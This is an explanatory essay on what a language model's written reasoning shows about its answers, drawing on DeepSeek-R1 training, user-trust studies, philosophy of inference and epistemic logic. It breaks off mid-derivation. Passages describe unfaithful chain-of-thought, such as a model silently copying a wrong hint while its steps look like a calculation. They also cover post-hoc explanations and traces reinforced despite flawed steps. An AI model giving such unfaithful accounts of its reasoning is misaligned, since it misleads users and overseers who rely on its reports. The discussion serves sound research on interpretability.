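# What a language model's stated reasoning licenses about its conclusion

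## What stated reasoning is and what people conclude from it

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their replies to questions often include steps or reasons as well as an answer, and these steps or reasons are the model's *stated reasoning*. People tend to use it as a teacher uses a student's working in an exam, to judge whether the answer is right and whether the student has the method. How far a model's stated reasoning supports either judgement depends partly on how the model produces it.

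### How a model writes out its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a common word fragment or symbol. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how the model turns the input tokens into lists of numbers, processes them together, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the same loop, which runs until the model draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because each token is drawn by chance, the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training, so the output reflects the training text, which may not match the facts.

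This loop is also why writing out steps can help a model. Whatever the model has already written becomes input for the next token, so a product worked out on one line is available on the next. A model that answers a question *q* directly draws its answer *a* from the probabilities p(*a* | *q*), while a model that first writes some steps *t* draws it from p(*a* | *q*, *t*). Text written before the answer in this way is called a *trace*, or chain of thought. At first people got traces by prompting. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how, in 2022, models were found to do better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" that write a trace without being asked.

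The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version of the model, R1-Zero, started from an ordinary language model and a template with one slot for reasoning and another for the answer. The model wrote sixteen outputs for each question. A rule-based program rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, with equal weight on each. Training then made each output more or less likely according to a score, which was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all sixteen outputs keep to the format and four have the right answer, those four each score about +1.73 and the other twelve each score about −0.58.

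That score applies to the output as a whole and doesn't depend on the reasoning steps, so a trace that reaches the right number through mistakes is reinforced as much as one that reaches it through good steps. DeepSeek deliberately left the steps unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the traces more readable but the model slightly worse at its tasks. So some of what makes a trace sound like a person thinking aloud was trained in to help readers.

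Some newer training does grade the steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". They trained a second model to give whole proofs a score of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The proof-writing model then learned from those scores. Someone who has only a trace often can't tell which kind of training the model had.

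### Explanations and summaries

An *explanation* is the stated reasoning that a model gives a user with or after its answer. When it comes after, the model draws it from p(*e* | *q*, *a*), where the answer is already part of the input, so the explanation cannot have affected the answer. It may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer, but it may also be *post-hoc reasoning*, meaning text written to fit an answer that was already fixed. A trace comes before the answer and so can affect it, but a trace can also be post-hoc if the question alone had fixed the answer before the first step appeared.

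Users of the leading commercial models usually see explanations and, at most, a summary of the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, no display setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes the summary, and most of the newer Claude models show it only if the developer asks for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company also hides the raw tokens, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands per answer, but provides a summary on request. Google outputs only what it calls thought summaries. Some other models, including DeepSeek-R1, show the full trace.

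People can easily mistake a summary of a model's chain of thought for the chain of thought itself. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that anyone could look at it. The company had actually released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Anthropic maintains that its own summaries preserve the key ideas, but when a summary skips a step, the reader cannot tell whether the model skipped it or the summariser cut it. The raw trace may also cover less of the work than it used to. OpenAI's Astra model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026).

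### Valid, sound and faithful

Two terms from logic, *valid* and *sound*, help in judging stated reasoning. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The premises are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if they were. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, in some US states no felon may vote, and some professional athletes there are felons, so some professional athletes there may not vote. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one may have one too, so a mistake in a model's steps doesn't show that its answer is wrong.

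The third word is *faithful*. Stated reasoning is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's answer, whether or not the argument is good. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which argues for judging faithfulness separately from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives an example of the difference. A model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates the third side, 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. Now suppose the prompt also contains a wrong hint that the perimeter is 32 cm, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The steps still look like a calculation, but they are unfaithful because the answer came from the hint.

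Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, requiring that the chain's reasoning also be correct. Requiring only that the chain accurately describe how the model reached its answer is more useful for sorting out errors, since a chain can accurately describe a bad inference.

### Two readings and a claim about causes

In a hypothetical example, a user tells a model that patients get 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight per day, in three equal doses, and asks how large each dose is for a patient who weighs 70 kg. The model writes that the patient needs 70 × 15 = 1,050 mg a day, so each dose is 350 mg.

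On the *guarantee reading*, those lines show that the answer is true, given the premises. A reader then has to check whether 350 follows from the dosing rule and the weight, and whether the rule and the weight are right. If the argument is sound, 350 mg is the correct dose regardless of who or what wrote it.

The *endorsed-pattern reading* takes the same lines as evidence about the model. They show a form of inference that the model accepts and would apply to similar cases: multiply the weight by the daily rate, then divide by the number of doses. This yields a prediction. Asked about a patient of 84 kg, the model should arrive at 84 × 15 = 1,260 mg a day, or 420 mg per dose. (Which of these readings a piece of stated reasoning deserves is partly a philosophical question, about what it is to infer one thing from another.)

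Either of the two readings can hold without the other. Suppose the drug has a maximum of 1,000 mg a day, which appears in neither the question nor the model's response. The right dose for the 70 kg patient is then about 333 mg, so 350 is wrong, although the model may well still follow the same pattern and give 420 for the heavier patient. The fault in the argument depends on what "15 mg per kg per day" means. If it means every patient without exception, the premise is false and the argument is valid but unsound. If it means the usual rule, the premise is true but 350 doesn't follow from it.

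Or suppose there is no maximum, and the model also answers 350 mg for the 84 kg patient. Perhaps 350 was a common dose in its training text. It got the first case right without following the pattern it had written out.

| | No daily maximum | Maximum of 1,000 mg a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers 350 mg for 70 kg and 420 mg for 84 kg | 350 is true; the model holds to the pattern | 350 is false; the model holds to the pattern |
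| Model answers 350 mg for both | 350 is true; the model does not hold to the pattern | 350 is false; the model does not hold to the pattern |

One answer does not settle which row a model belongs in. The program samples its tokens randomly, so a single answer of 350 for the heavier patient could be a slip, and holding to a pattern is better understood as a matter of frequency. It is also unclear which cases count as "similar". A model might follow the pattern at any body weight but fail to when the drug is given in two doses a day or the weight is in pounds.

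People often also claim that the model answered 350 *because* it went through those steps. Calling the steps faithful means accepting this causal claim, but neither reading needs it. A sound argument establishes its conclusion even if the model settled on 350 before writing a word. A model could also apply the weight rule reliably through some internal computation while the written steps have no effect on its answer, and its answer for 84 kg would still be 420. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chain can be easy to check yet have no causal link to the answer, and how an answer can depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone to check. For a trace, the causal claim can be about the written words themselves, and experimenters test it by cutting or altering them. An explanation written after the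 answer can't have caused it, so the claim can only be about the process the explanation describes.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust such models. In the dosing case, this means trusting the model to get the next patient's dose right.

### What readers conclude in practice

Ordinary users mostly face the guarantee question, which is whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates this question about AI answers to science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and each condition had 25 participants. Those who saw only the answer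 judged 57.3% of answers correct. The figure was 58.5% with a summary of the trace, 64.5% with the raw trace, and 66.0% with an explanation that argued for the answer.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only in part. Most of the extra acceptance was of right answers, which participants accepted 60.9% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 76.0% when they also saw the trace. For wrong answers, the reported precision and recall imply acceptance rates of about 53% with the answer alone, 55% with the trace and 58% with the explanation, which are small differences for groups of this size. It is more worrying that participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers in four of the five conditions. The rate fell below half, to about 47%, only when the explanation argued both for and against the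 answer.

Researchers more often draw the causal conclusion. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 treat the chain as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did. AI companies encourage this in their documentation. Google tells developers that thought summaries let them see how Gemini "arrived at its conclusion", and Anthropic writes that Claude draws on its thinking to produce the final answer.

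Readers notice some kinds of fault in stated reasoning more often than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one chain of reasoning that led to a moral verdict on a pictured scene, and planted errors in most of the chains. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those that left out a premise or a step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the chains that had no planted error. Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82).

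The unmentioned maximum in the dosing example is an omission. Moral scenes are very different from dose arithmetic, and a pharmacist who knew the drug would presumably do better than 39%. But Park and colleagues also examined reasoning chains from six models without planting anything in them, and omissions were the most frequent error there too.

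## Deciding whether to read the reasoning as a guarantee or as an endorsed pattern

*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) distinguishes an argument, which is a set of propositions consisting of premises and a conclusion, from an inference, which is a movement of thought from some beliefs to another. The guarantee reading treats a model's text as an argument, while the endorsed-pattern reading treats it as a sign of an inference. The second reading therefore raises the question of what inferring is, which philosophers disagree about.

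Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase, and a customer who bought a lamp on 3 March asks a model for the last day to return it. The model writes that March has 31 days, so the thirtieth day after 3 March is 2 April. Anyone with a calendar can check that this follows. That check doesn't show whether the model would also count correctly for a lamp bought in April, because that depends on the model.

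### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Sometimes one thought sets off another without the thinker inferring the second from the first. Boghossian describes a gloomy person who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The standard example of a real inference in *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) is someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Boghossian explains the difference with the *taking condition*: to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

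The trouble with this condition goes back to Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise doesn't accept Z yet, so Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles has to add D (if A, B and C are true, Z must be true), and then E. Months later he is still adding premises, and the Tortoise says that several million more are to come.

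If taking the premises to support the conclusion were just one more belief to reason from, using that belief would require a further inference, which would need its own such belief, and so on without end. Boghossian once thought this problem couldn't be solved but now offers two replies. First, a thinker can come to take the premises to support the conclusion by intuition, without an earlier inference. Second, this state can guide the thinker to the conclusion without a further inference, much as a tennis player who intends to play a backhand to any ball on the left doesn't have to reason about each ball.

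McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, grant that intuitions may need no justification, but they don't see how an intuition could lead anyone to a conclusion except as another premise. They also doubt that children, who plainly reason, have the concept of one thing supporting another. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they get by inference.

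Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't draw the conclusion, even after accepting the further premise that the conclusion follows. This matters for the guarantee reading, whether or not inferring requires taking the premises to support the conclusion. A model can add that the step is valid, that it has double-checked, and that the answer must therefore be right, but each of these sentences is another premise. Readers get the guarantee only when they go from the premises to the conclusion themselves, or run a program that does. The lines a model has written don't force its next line either. In the perimeter example of Barez and colleagues, the sides add up to 30 cm, but the model writes 32 because of a hint.

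Boghossian regards the "so" or "therefore" that people always put before a conclusion as a sign that they take their premises to support it, even if only tacitly. The word is much weaker evidence of this when a model writes "so the thirtieth day is 2 April", because the model has learned from human text where people put "so". Boghossian excludes machines from inference for a different reason. Inference in his sense is something thinkers control and answer for, and people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning; at best they hold the designers, builders or users responsible. That is a good reason not to blame the model for miscounting a date, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will miscount the next one.

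### Endorsement without consciousness

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, give an account that is easier to apply to machines because it starts from psychology and leaves responsibility out. In a *bare inferential transition*, as they define it, both thoughts have a sentence-like structure, with parts that combine in a definite way. A logical rule in the system's architecture leads from the first thought to the second because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the step. The rule is a fact about how the system works, so the thinker needs no belief about it and Carroll's regress doesn't start.

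They contrast such transitions, which respond to evidence, with associations, which respond only to conditioning. Someone who eats a banana every morning may come to associate the thought of eating a banana with the thought of eating something yellow. Someone else may infer the second thought from the first. Both then learn that bananas are really red and that their past experience was an elaborate prank. The person who made the inference stops concluding "yellow", but the other keeps thinking of yellow until enough experience of bananas that aren't yellow has broken the link.

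An inferential transition is *rich* if the thinker is also disposed to endorse it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Her mind still follows the rule, so when she thinks that apples are red and that red things are coloured, she ends up thinking that apples are coloured. But she would reject that step. Most people would endorse it, which for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum means that they are disposed to think "apples are red, *therefore* they are coloured".

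On the endorsed-pattern reading, the model both accepts a form of inference and would apply it. These need separate tests because either can occur without the other. The logician applies a rule that she doesn't accept, and a model could easily do the opposite, approving of counting the days whenever anyone asks but then answering by some shortcut.

Neither kind of transition has to be conscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people saw "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This primed them for the conclusion q. Flashing q instead did not prime them for p, which doesn't follow. Boghossian doesn't require taking to be conscious either, and compares tacit taking to how a practised owner unlocks a phone without thinking about the steps. So a user doesn't have to settle whether models are conscious before asking what they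 endorse.

One "therefore" is not enough to count as endorsement by a model, because a disposition shows itself over many occasions. The model should also accept the step when someone else proposes it in different words and with different dates, object to a count that breaks the rule, and correct its own answer when shown the conflict. These criteria concern what the model would write, so a system with no inner experience could meet them.

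Such dispositions are enough for someone who wants to rely on the model, and in one respect they are more useful than a bare inferential transition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a rule as part of a system's architecture if it describes what the system would do without performance errors, even if errors are so common that the system seldom follows it. A rule the model seldom follows is no use to a shop owner with a hundred customers waiting, who would be happy with a model that counts correctly 999 times in 1,000, even if its internal process has no sentence-like structure.

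### Licences and commitments

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle took a different lesson from Carroll. In *"If", "So", and "Because"* (1950), he argued that "if p, then q" is not a premise in the argument "p, so q". Knowing the conditional is more like holding a railway ticket from p to q, and drawing the conclusion is like making the journey. On this view, Achilles' mistake was to keep writing conditionals in the notebook as if they were premises.

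On this view, a model that explains the lamp's deadline gives the reader a general licence to infer that the last day for returning an item is the thirtieth day after it was bought. The licence can be bad, for example because the shop really counts from delivery. Even if the licence is good, the model may not use it to reach its own conclusions. Readers can also apply the licence without the model.

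Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats giving reasons as a social practice in which asserting something means undertaking a commitment. The speaker licenses others to use the claim as a premise and takes on a duty to defend or withdraw it if challenged. The participants keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to. McHugh and Way similarly describe a condition on inference, weaker than Boghossian's, under which anyone who infers q from p is *committed* to p's supporting q, even if they never think about whether it does.

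This fits a model's text better than the taking condition does, because commitments are statuses that listeners and readers track, and they can do so without looking inside the speaker. Suppose the model's text gives 2 April as the last day because March has 31 days. The reader can then hold the model to the consequence that the deadline for a purchase on 3 April is 3 May, a day later in the month, since April has only 30 days. If the model's later text denies this, it should include an explanation or a retraction.

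But a commitment is a standard that people often fail to meet. A reader who tracks the model's commitments can work out what it *ought* to say about April if it stands by its reasons about March, but needs its record to judge whether it will. Challenging a step is informative only when the model's reaction depends on the merits. A model that withdraws a sound step as readily as a faulty one when the user objects has not endorsed either. It is also unclear who carries the commitment from one conversation to the next. If the model contradicts itself to another customer tomorrow, the shop is presumably responsible.

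### The dispute over whether models infer at all

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find the case that models reason tenuous on demanding accounts such as Boghossian's, partly because these accounts require beliefs. They report that Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find good evidence that models have internal representations, but that it remains debatable whether these amount to beliefs. On accounts that require only the right kind of transition between representations, Millière and Buckner find the evidence that models reason increasingly suggestive.

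Sceptics point to what models are. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, describes a language model as a Markov kernel, meaning a function κ that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over what comes next. Nothing in the training objective makes this function respect logic. Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model nevertheless approximates it. One is how much the distribution shifts when someone rewrites the context in a way that makes no logical difference; ideally the shift stays below some small ε. The other concerns a rule such as modus ponens. If the rule leads from x to y, the model should satisfy

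κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every such pair, with δ as small as possible.

These measures show how little a regularity guarantees. A model with a δ of 0.02 for some rule draws the right conclusion at least 98% of the time. If it draws each conclusion with a probability of exactly 0.98, it completes a fifty-step argument without error only about 36% of the time, since 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. Højer is right that the guarantee can't come from the kind of system that wrote the text, though it can still come from the text itself if all fifty steps are valid. A user who reads the reasoning as an endorsed pattern would hope to find a small δ across many contexts.

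Højer also concludes that models are not genuine reasoners, and prefers to say that they perform "inference" in the statistician's sense of generalising from data. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly argues that a model writes "fire" after "smoke" because the words often occur together, with no grasp of causes. The Markov description doesn't by itself establish that models can't reason, because any program with a limited memory is a Markov kernel, including one that applies modus ponens without fail. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from a model's training on next-token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does, which they call the redescription fallacy. Finding out what the function computes requires examining trained models.

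In one such study, which Millière and Buckner report, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to follow chains of assignments in programs, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b; what is c?" The network first used shallow tricks, then learned a general mechanism that worked for any names and values. This mechanism comes close to a bare inferential transition, though it is an open question whether the network's internal states have the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. The findings are more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general circuit for syllogisms, but the model's knowledge of the world could override it when the valid conclusion was unbelievable, a kind of mistake people also make.

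Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if models think at all, they probably only associate. They use the test from the banana example, by which a transition is associative if only conditioning, not reasons, can change it. Further training on text works like the fading of an old association. A model that has learned to continue "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings works like reward and punishment.

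Conversation is the hard case for Gottlieb and colleagues, because models do seem to respond to reasons in a chat. A model shown that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 answers that 4 goes with 9, and they grant that this doesn't look much like association. They reply that a thinker must believe a consideration for it to be the thinker's own reason, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights (the numbers set during training), and that the weights don't change during a chat.

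This reply seems too strong. Boghossian counts movements between suppositions as inference, and people often suppose something for the length of a conversation without adding it to their lasting beliefs. The contents of a model's context could serve as suppositions of this kind. In any case, the user cares about the behaviour that the test was meant to detect. If the customer adds that the shop counts from delivery, and the lamp arrived on 5 March, a model that follows its pattern will change its answer to 4 April. If it still answers 2 April, something like association more likely explains the answer, and the reasons it gave are a poor guide to its next one.

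Others think that models do reason, in a less demanding sense. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. A system can have this ability by imitating people who think aloud, checking what it has written and trying again. Understanding is useful but not required, just as people can apply a method without grasping why it works. They add that such reasoning is brittle, and that one wrong step can carry through to the answer. Their definition is based on results, so it doesn't guarantee that the model would follow the same written steps next time.

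Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models have a general ability to make inferences. They regularly draw reasonable conclusions about very different subjects, such as causes, other people's aims and numbers, and combine them in a single answer. They can't do this by copying, because no body of text is large enough to contain every question with its answer. Rothschild attributes this ability to language itself, which makes prediction manageable by leaving out most of the detail of a scene. *War and Peace*, for example, takes up about as much storage as half a minute of poor-quality video. He also wrote that models were weak at the careful reasoning that logic and mathematics need, but that claim is already out of date, since an OpenAI model has now solved the unit distance problem.

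Rothschild's argument is good evidence that models have at least some patterns that carry over to new cases, which the endorsed-pattern reading requires. It doesn't show that a particular explanation describes one of those patterns.

### Choosing by what the answer is for

For a single answer that the user can check, the guarantee reading is enough, and the user doesn't need to settle the dispute about inference. A customer who wants to know the last day for returning a lamp can count the days on a calendar. Once the count comes out at 2 April, it makes no difference whether the model inferred the date, reached it by association or guessed. The same goes for a proof that a mathematician can follow line by line.

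If the shop instead lets the model answer every customer without supervision, it can't check the answers in advance, so it has to rely on the endorsed pattern. As with the drug doses, a valid argument about one case is little help. The model may write out a correct count but get its dates by going to the same date in the next month and subtracting a day. That method works for 3 March but gives 2 May for 3 April, which is a day too early.

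A model can also follow its pattern and still be wrong, as the drug's unmentioned maximum showed. Sometimes the pattern itself is at fault. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a mind could hold a bad rule as firmly as a good one. Their example is affirming the consequent, which means inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q". Suppose the shop pays the return postage if an item arrived broken. A model might conclude that the lamp arrived broken because the shop paid the postage. It might reason the same way about every kettle and chair, and defend the step whenever asked. Its next answer would be easy to predict, but the argument would be invalid every time, because the shop may have other reasons to pay.

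Ryle's ticket suggests how the shop could rely less on the model. The shop can ask the model once for the general rule, check that rule against the shop's own terms, and put the formula into a spreadsheet, which will count to thirty correctly every time. This works only where someone can write down the whole rule. If the shop wants the model to judge from a customer's description whether a lamp shows signs of use, it has no formula to put in a spreadsheet and must rely on the model to judge the next lamp as it judged the last.

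## Writing the reasoning out in epistemic logic

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. It has formulas for "this is true", "this agent knows it" and, in some versions, "this is the agent's reason for believing it". It is therefore well suited to stating the guarantee reading and the endorsed-pattern reading exactly, and to working out what a written step adds to the premises, which in the standard version is nothing.

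### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the basis for the standard version in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains, he started from *possible worlds*, the different ways things could be. An agent's information is compatible with some of these worlds and rules out the rest. The agent knows p (written Kp) if p is true in every compatible world. Suppose a nurse has read in a patient's chart that the patient weighs 70 kg, but hasn't read the drug's label. The patient weighs 70 kg in every world compatible with her information, so she knows the weight. The drug has a daily maximum in some of these worlds but not in others, so she doesn't know whether it has one.

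Three principles govern K:

- Closure: K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq). An agent who knows that p implies q, and knows p, also knows q.
- Generalisation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Kp. Agents know every theorem.
- Factivity: Kp → p. Whatever an agent knows is true.

Closure and generalisation follow from the definition of K. If p and p → q are both true in every compatible world, then q is too. A theorem is true in every world, so it is true in every compatible one. Factivity also requires that the actual world always be among the compatible ones. Logics of belief drop this condition, because people can believe falsehoods.

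Now take the dosing example. Let R be the rule that every patient, without exception, gets 15 mg per kilogram per day in three equal doses. Let W be the claim that the patient weighs 70 kg, and D the claim that each dose is 350 mg. Count arithmetic among the logic's theorems. If the nurse knows R and W, then:

1. R → (W → D) is a theorem, by arithmetic.
2. K(R → (W → D)), by generalisation.
3. K(W → D), by closure, because she knows R.
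4. KD, by closure again, because she knows W.

The nurse knows the dose as soon as she knows the rule and the weight, before anyone does the arithmetic. Writing out 70 × 15 = 1,050 and 1,050 ÷ 3 = 350 doesn't rule out any worlds, because these equations are true in all of them. The same goes for long proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) points out that Fermat's Last Theorem is logically equivalent to 0 = 0, since both are provable. So anyone who knows that 0 = 0 would also know Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

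Agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know, which is the problem of *logical omniscience*. Moving from knowledge to belief doesn't solve it, because agents also believe every logical consequence of what they believe in every model of this kind, whichever worlds their information rules out.

Hintikka saw the problem and wrote that a person "may fail to see that p entails q". He suggested calling q *defensible* for someone who knows p, and its denial indefensible. Critics objected that this blames a proposition for the person's limited abilities. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that neither of Hintikka's two responses to the problem succeeds.

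K makes sense as a description of what follows from someone's information, whether or not they have worked it out. The conclusion of a valid argument follows from its premises in this sense, and the written steps help a reader see that it does. This is close to the guarantee reading. This logic can't represent the endorsed-pattern reading, because every agent in it follows every valid pattern, so agents can't differ in this respect.

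### Repairs, and what a written step does in each

Logical omniscience is the wrong assumption for some applications. Many codes are secure only because nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time, but a logically omniscient attacker who knew such a number would also know its factors. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares several ways of describing agents who aren't logically omniscient.

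One option is to add awareness. An agent then *explicitly* knows a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible and she is aware of it. A written step could make her aware of a consequence she knew only implicitly. But if awareness just means having the sentence in mind, a multiple-choice question that listed "350 mg" would give the nurse explicit knowledge of the dose. To avoid this, awareness would have to mean something like having worked the answer out, which is what needed explaining.

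A recent, related approach has the same weakness. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, treat people as ignorant about a claim if they don't grasp its topic. This explains well why William III of England could consider whether to avoid a war with France but not whether to avoid a nuclear one. But the topic of a complex claim is the combined topics of its parts, so a nurse who grasps weights and doses also grasps the topic of any calculation about them, however long. On this account, she isn't ignorant of the calculation's result if it is true in every world she considers possible.

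Hintikka later suggested adding *impossible worlds*, in which the laws of logic can fail. A hurried nurse may not have ruled out a world where 70 × 15 is 1,150. Doing the multiplication on paper rules it out, so a written step can change what the nurse knows. The problem is that an impossible world is formally just a list of the sentences that count as true there, and any list is allowed.

A third approach, algorithmic knowledge, seems suited to computers. The agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any sentence, and knows the sentences for which it returns "Yes". Someone could treat a language model as such an algorithm by asking it whether the dose is 350 mg, although a model may answer "Yes" one time and "No" another. The definition doesn't require a "Yes" to be correct. Halpern and Pucella define a *sound* algorithm as one that returns "Yes" only for sentences that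 are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of those worlds. To trust a model on the guarantee reading without checking its steps, a user would need evidence that the model is sound and that the actual world is among those it considers possible.

For any finite list of sentences, each of these three approaches can describe an agent who knows exactly the sentences on the list. The agent could know R, W and R → (W → D) but not D, or know both D and its negation. Halpern and Pucella show that no principle about knowledge therefore holds for all such agents. (With awareness or impossible worlds, requiring every agent to consider at least one ordinary possible world rules out contradictory knowledge but not the gaps. With algorithmic knowledge, the requirement makes no difference, since the algorithm can still return "Yes" for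 both D and its negation.) So these logics can describe any set of answers a model might give, but they don't predict its answer to the next question, which the endorsed-pattern reading requires.

Belief bases come closer to how a language model works. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) gives each agent a base of sentences, which need not include everything that follows from them. Agents explicitly believe what is in their base, and implicitly believe what follows from it together with the common ground. In his example, two agents each have p in their base, and it is common ground that p implies q. Both implicitly believe q, though neither has it in their base. The text in a model's context could serve as its base, with arithmetic as common ground. Writing "1,050 mg a day" would then turn an implicit belief into an explicit one that the model can use in the next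 line.

A wrong line can enter the base as easily as a correct one. If the base contains both 1,050 mg and 1,150 mg as the same patient's daily total, no world fits it, so the agent implicitly believes every statement. Lorini avoids this by requiring consistency, but a model's text may be inconsistent.

Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded epistemic logic*, limit how many layers of knowledge about knowledge an agent can handle. "Anna knows that Ben knows that it is raining" has two layers. They apply this limit to a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can see each other's mud but not their own. The muddy children work out that they are muddy from one another's silence. If there are k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve the puzzle. But closure still holds, and a calculation about doses has no layers of knowledge, however many lines it takes,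 so even the shallowest agent knows every consequence of what it knows about doses. Arthaud and Rinard mention other logics that limit the number of inferential steps or the amount of computation, which are closer to what a written derivation saves its reader.

### Justification logic

Justification logic records the reasoning in its formulas. In the formula t:F, F is a claim and t is a *justification term*, a symbol for a piece of evidence or a derivation. Sergei Artemov introduced the first such system, the Logic of Proofs, in 1995. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has to explain how they know that Abraham Lincoln was tall will mention books and photographs rather than say that he was tall in all the worlds compatible with their information.

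Terms consist of variables, constants and operations. Variables such as x and y stand for unspecified reasons. Constants such as a and b stand for reasons that the logic doesn't analyse further, and they go with axioms that the agent simply accepts. A list of these axioms with their constants is called a *constant specification*. The most important operation is application:

s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)

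If s justifies "F implies G" and t justifies F, then the combined term s·t justifies G. This is the closure principle again, except that the conclusion is now labeled with the justifications it depends on. Another operation, sum, pools evidence, so s + t justifies whatever s or t justifies alone, just as two volumes of an encyclopedia together support whatever either one supports.

If every axiom has a constant, then every theorem F has some term p for which p:F is also a theorem. The proof builds p by going through the derivation of F line by line, giving each axiom its constant and turning each use of modus ponens into one application, so p is in effect a transcript of the derivation. Some omniscience remains, because every theorem has a justification. But a proof of 0 = 0 no longer counts as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a long derivation has a long term.

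Here is the term for the drug dose. Let T be the claim that the patient needs 1,050 mg a day. The user's question supplies the premises, x:R and y:W. The model relies on two steps of arithmetic, which have to join the axioms so that the constant specification can include them: a:(R → (W → T)) for the multiplication and b:(R → (T → D)) for the division. Then application gives:

1. (a·x):(W → T)
2. ((a·x)·y):T
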